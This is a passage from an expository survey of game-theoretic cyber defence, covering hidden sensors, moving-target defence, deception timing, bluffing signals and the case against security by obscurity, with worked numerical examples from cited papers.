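A defender can also keep the existence of a sensor secret. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier game in which an attacker jams the sensors a defender queries. In the extended game, the defender also has one sensor that the attacker doesn't know about. The attacker sees everything that happens, so the first use of this sensor reveals it. The attacker may still need time before it can jam the sensor, perhaps because it has to install equipment nearby.

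The paper models this as a hypergame, in which the players have different ideas of what game they are playing. Working backwards, it first finds the situations from which the defender is certain to reach its goal if it reveals the sensor immediately, given the attacker's delay in responding. It then looks for a way to reach one of those situations while the attacker still believes the old set of sensors is in use. For example, if the attacker needs three steps to respond, the defender might wait until three good readings are enough to finish the task.

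Udupa and colleagues also prove that a defender who wants to be certain of success gains nothing by acting in ways the attacker doesn't expect while keeping the sensor hidden. Doing so would only alert the attacker that its understanding of the game was wrong in some way. The method assumes that the defender knows how long the attacker will take to respond, which may be hard to estimate.

### Making old observations expire

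An attacker's knowledge of a system is useful only while it remains accurate. A moving-target defence changes the system from time to time, for example by switching its network addresses, programming language or database. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) studies when to switch and what to switch to. The attacker in its model knows the defender's strategy and the previous configuration, but not the current one.

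Each switch has a cost, so the defender shouldn't switch too often. Suppose there are two possible configurations, the defender draws one at random at the start of each period, and the attacker guesses right half the time. A correct attack takes one unit of time on average, with an exponential distribution, and then does 10 units of damage per unit of time until the next draw. The defender's average cost per unit of time is:

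| Length of each period | If each change costs 1 | If each change costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 9.07 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 4.81 |

The best period is about 0.8 in the first case and 3 in the second. In this example, a change cannot prevent more than 5 units of damage, because it only makes the attacker start again. If the defender loses more than that by making a change, the defender should make changes as rarely as the rules allow.

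Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on published software vulnerabilities. The system could run PHP or Python with either MySQL or PostgreSQL, and each period could last between 0.1 and 2.6 units. Once switching costs had more than a modest weight, every strategy they tested used the longest period. When switching costs were low, the best strategy moved between the two PostgreSQL configurations, so the attacker could be sure of the database but not the language. When they were high, the defender settled permanently in one configuration, which the attacker then knew.

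Deception also becomes less effective as the attacker gathers evidence. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is a decoy, and each interaction with a decoy produces evidence that is twice as likely to come from a decoy as from a real machine. The odds that the machine is a decoy rise from 1:9 to 8:9 after three interactions and 16:9 after four, so after the fourth the attacker thinks it is probably a decoy. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, call the time during which the defender keeps an advantage from deception a "window of superiority". They plan when to replace one deception with another, given a limited number of switches, and report that good timing improved total rewards by at least 40% in their numerical study.

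### Sending the attacker a signal

Sometimes a defender does better by telling the attacker something. In a signalling game, a sender who knows a private fact sends a message to a receiver, who sees it and then acts.

Suppose a drone watches a wildlife reserve, and one third of the time rangers are close enough to respond. A poacher gains 1 if the rangers are far away and loses 1 if they are near. The defender loses 1 when the poacher succeeds and nothing otherwise. Without a signal, the poacher expects to gain 1/3, so always goes ahead.

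The drone can flash a light to warn that rangers are near. If it flashes only when this is true, the poacher leaves when it sees a flash and otherwise goes ahead safely, so the defender loses as much as before. But the drone can also bluff. If it flashes half the time when the rangers are far away, a flash means that they are near with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2.

That is just enough to make the poacher leave, if it breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The defender's average loss is then halved:

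| Drone's rule | Poacher's response to a flash | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never flash | – | 0.67 |
| Flash only when the rangers are near | Leaves | 0.67 |
| Also flash half the time when they are far away | Leaves | 0.33 |
| The same rule, but the drone is wrong about the rangers 10% of the time | Goes ahead | 0.67 |
| Flash 41% of the time when the rangers seem far away, allowing for the same errors | Leaves | 0.35 |

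A defender who ignores a 10% error loses the whole benefit. The errors add a few false flashes and cancel a few true ones, which lowers the chance that a flash is genuine from 50% to 46%. The poacher then stops believing any of them. A defender who allows for the errors can keep almost all the benefit by bluffing slightly less.

The bluff also works only if the defender commits to a fixed rule for when to flash the light, for example by programming it into the drone, and if poachers have seen enough flashes to know how often they are genuine. In the games studied in *Deception by Design* (2015), the sender instead chooses its message after learning the private fact, and the message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. A drone operator with that freedom would flash the light every time the rangers were far away, and poachers would learn to ignore it.

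The receiver may have some way to spot a lie. *Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (2017) adds a detector that gives the receiver evidence about the sender. If the poacher recognises a quarter of the bluffs, the drone can bluff two thirds of the time instead of half, because an unrecognised flash is still genuine half the time. The defender's loss stays at 0.33 and starts to rise only when the poacher recognises more than half the bluffs.

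#### Misleading an attacker who watches the defences

A defender's actions can also be signals. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who knows which of several sites holds the real asset and an attacker who knows only the odds. At each step, the defender reinforces one site while the attacker moves across a map. The attacker sees which site the defender reinforces and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Reinforcing a decoy may mislead the attacker but leaves the real asset weaker.

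Such a game is hard to solve because the attacker's belief depends on the defender's strategy, so the equations multiply unknown beliefs by unknown strategies. The paper removes these products by treating the joint probability of each asset location and each sequence of play as a single unknown. The game then becomes a linear program that standard software can solve, although the program's size grows exponentially with the number of steps.

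The test case is a 4 × 4 grid with two sites. The real asset is at site 0 with probability 0.2 and at site 1 with probability 0.8. The defender gains 1 for each step spent reinforcing the real asset before the attacker reaches either site, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real asset.

At the start, the defender reinforces site 0 with probability 71% if the asset is there and 16% if it isn't. An attacker who sees site 0 reinforced raises its estimate of the chance that the asset is there from 20% to 53%. The defender then reinforces site 0 wherever the asset is, so the attacker learns nothing more and has no reason to prefer either site where the routes to them divide.

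| What the attacker learns about the asset's location | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The exact location | −20.6 |
| Only what the defender's actions reveal | −16.7 |
| Nothing beyond the initial odds | −16.0 |

Pan and colleagues compare the first two rows and report a 19% improvement. The third row assumes that the attacker can't see the defender's actions, so the defender would always reinforce the real asset and the attacker would head for the likelier site. In this zero-sum game, deception recovers most of what the defender loses by being watched, but hiding the defender's actions would be slightly better. In the drone example, which is general-sum, sending a signal was better than sending none.

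An honest defender who always reinforced the real asset would also get −16.7 if the attacker kept to its equilibrium strategy. But the attacker would soon notice, and the defender's payoff would fall to −20.6.

### The case against secrecy

Security engineers have long warned against relying on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. One common argument for it is that outsiders can find and report flaws in an open system, while a closed system leaves its flaws for criminals to find.

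*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this argument as a game. Some hackers report the flaws they find and others exploit them. Each hacker picks one system to examine. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. The first hacker to find a flaw gets a reward, and more skilled hackers are more likely to be first. Malicious hackers tend to get larger rewards, because a serious flaw can be worth far more to a criminal than a company would pay for a report.

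The cost of examining a closed system acts as a filter. Only hackers who expect a large reward will pay it, and these are disproportionately malicious. Suppose 20% of hackers are malicious, rewards follow exponential distributions with an average of 2 for malicious hackers and 1 for the others, and everyone is equally skilled. With ten hackers on average and an examination cost of 1.7, a hacker chooses the closed system if its reward is above 3. Malicious hackers then make up 17% of those who examine the open system and 53% of those who examine the closed one. The chances of each outcome are:

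| Who finds a flaw first | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker who reports it | 83% | 27% |
| A malicious hacker | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody | almost 0% | 43% |

#### When the result holds

Park and Park prove that whoever finds a flaw is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed than if it is open. They also prove that a malicious hacker is more likely overall to be the first into the closed system, but only if there are enough hackers. In the example above, with three hackers on average instead of ten, a malicious hacker would break into the closed system about 11% of the time and the open one about 16%, because usually nobody would examine the closed system. Secrecy can therefore protect an obscure system that few people would bother to attack.

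The number of hackers required depends on how much the two groups' rewards differ. With 20% of hackers malicious and average rewards of 2 and 1, Park and Park calculate that 28 hackers are enough in every setting they tried. With averages of 2 and 1.9, the number ranges from 15 to 4,303. These are conservative upper limits. The stronger result also requires that malicious hackers be more common among those with very large rewards, and that examining an open system have no cost for at least some well-meaning hackers. If examining either system has a cost for every hacker, the proof fails for very large numbers of hackers, although Park and Park expect the result to hold in practice.

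The model stops when somebody finds a flaw. It counts a reported flaw as a success for the defender, even if the repair takes months and criminals use the report in the meantime. Park and Park note that AI tools already find flaws faster than developers can fix them. They expect this to strengthen their result by discouraging people from reporting flaws, but do not model repair delays.

#### Hiding a design, a key or a random choice

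The argument against secrecy applies to the design of a system, which outsiders can help to improve, but not to a cryptographic key or the position of today's guard, which nobody can make safer by inspecting it. If a key or position leaks, the defender can also easily draw a new one, whereas a design may be in use at many sites for years.

Stackelberg models of security make the same distinction when they let the attacker know the defender's probabilities but not the action the defender ends up taking. A detector that never moves is more like a design, because an attacker who finds it once will always know where it is. In the example with nodes B and C, the defender could publish its rule for choosing between them at random and keep only the day's choice secret, and the attacker would still succeed at most 40% of the time.
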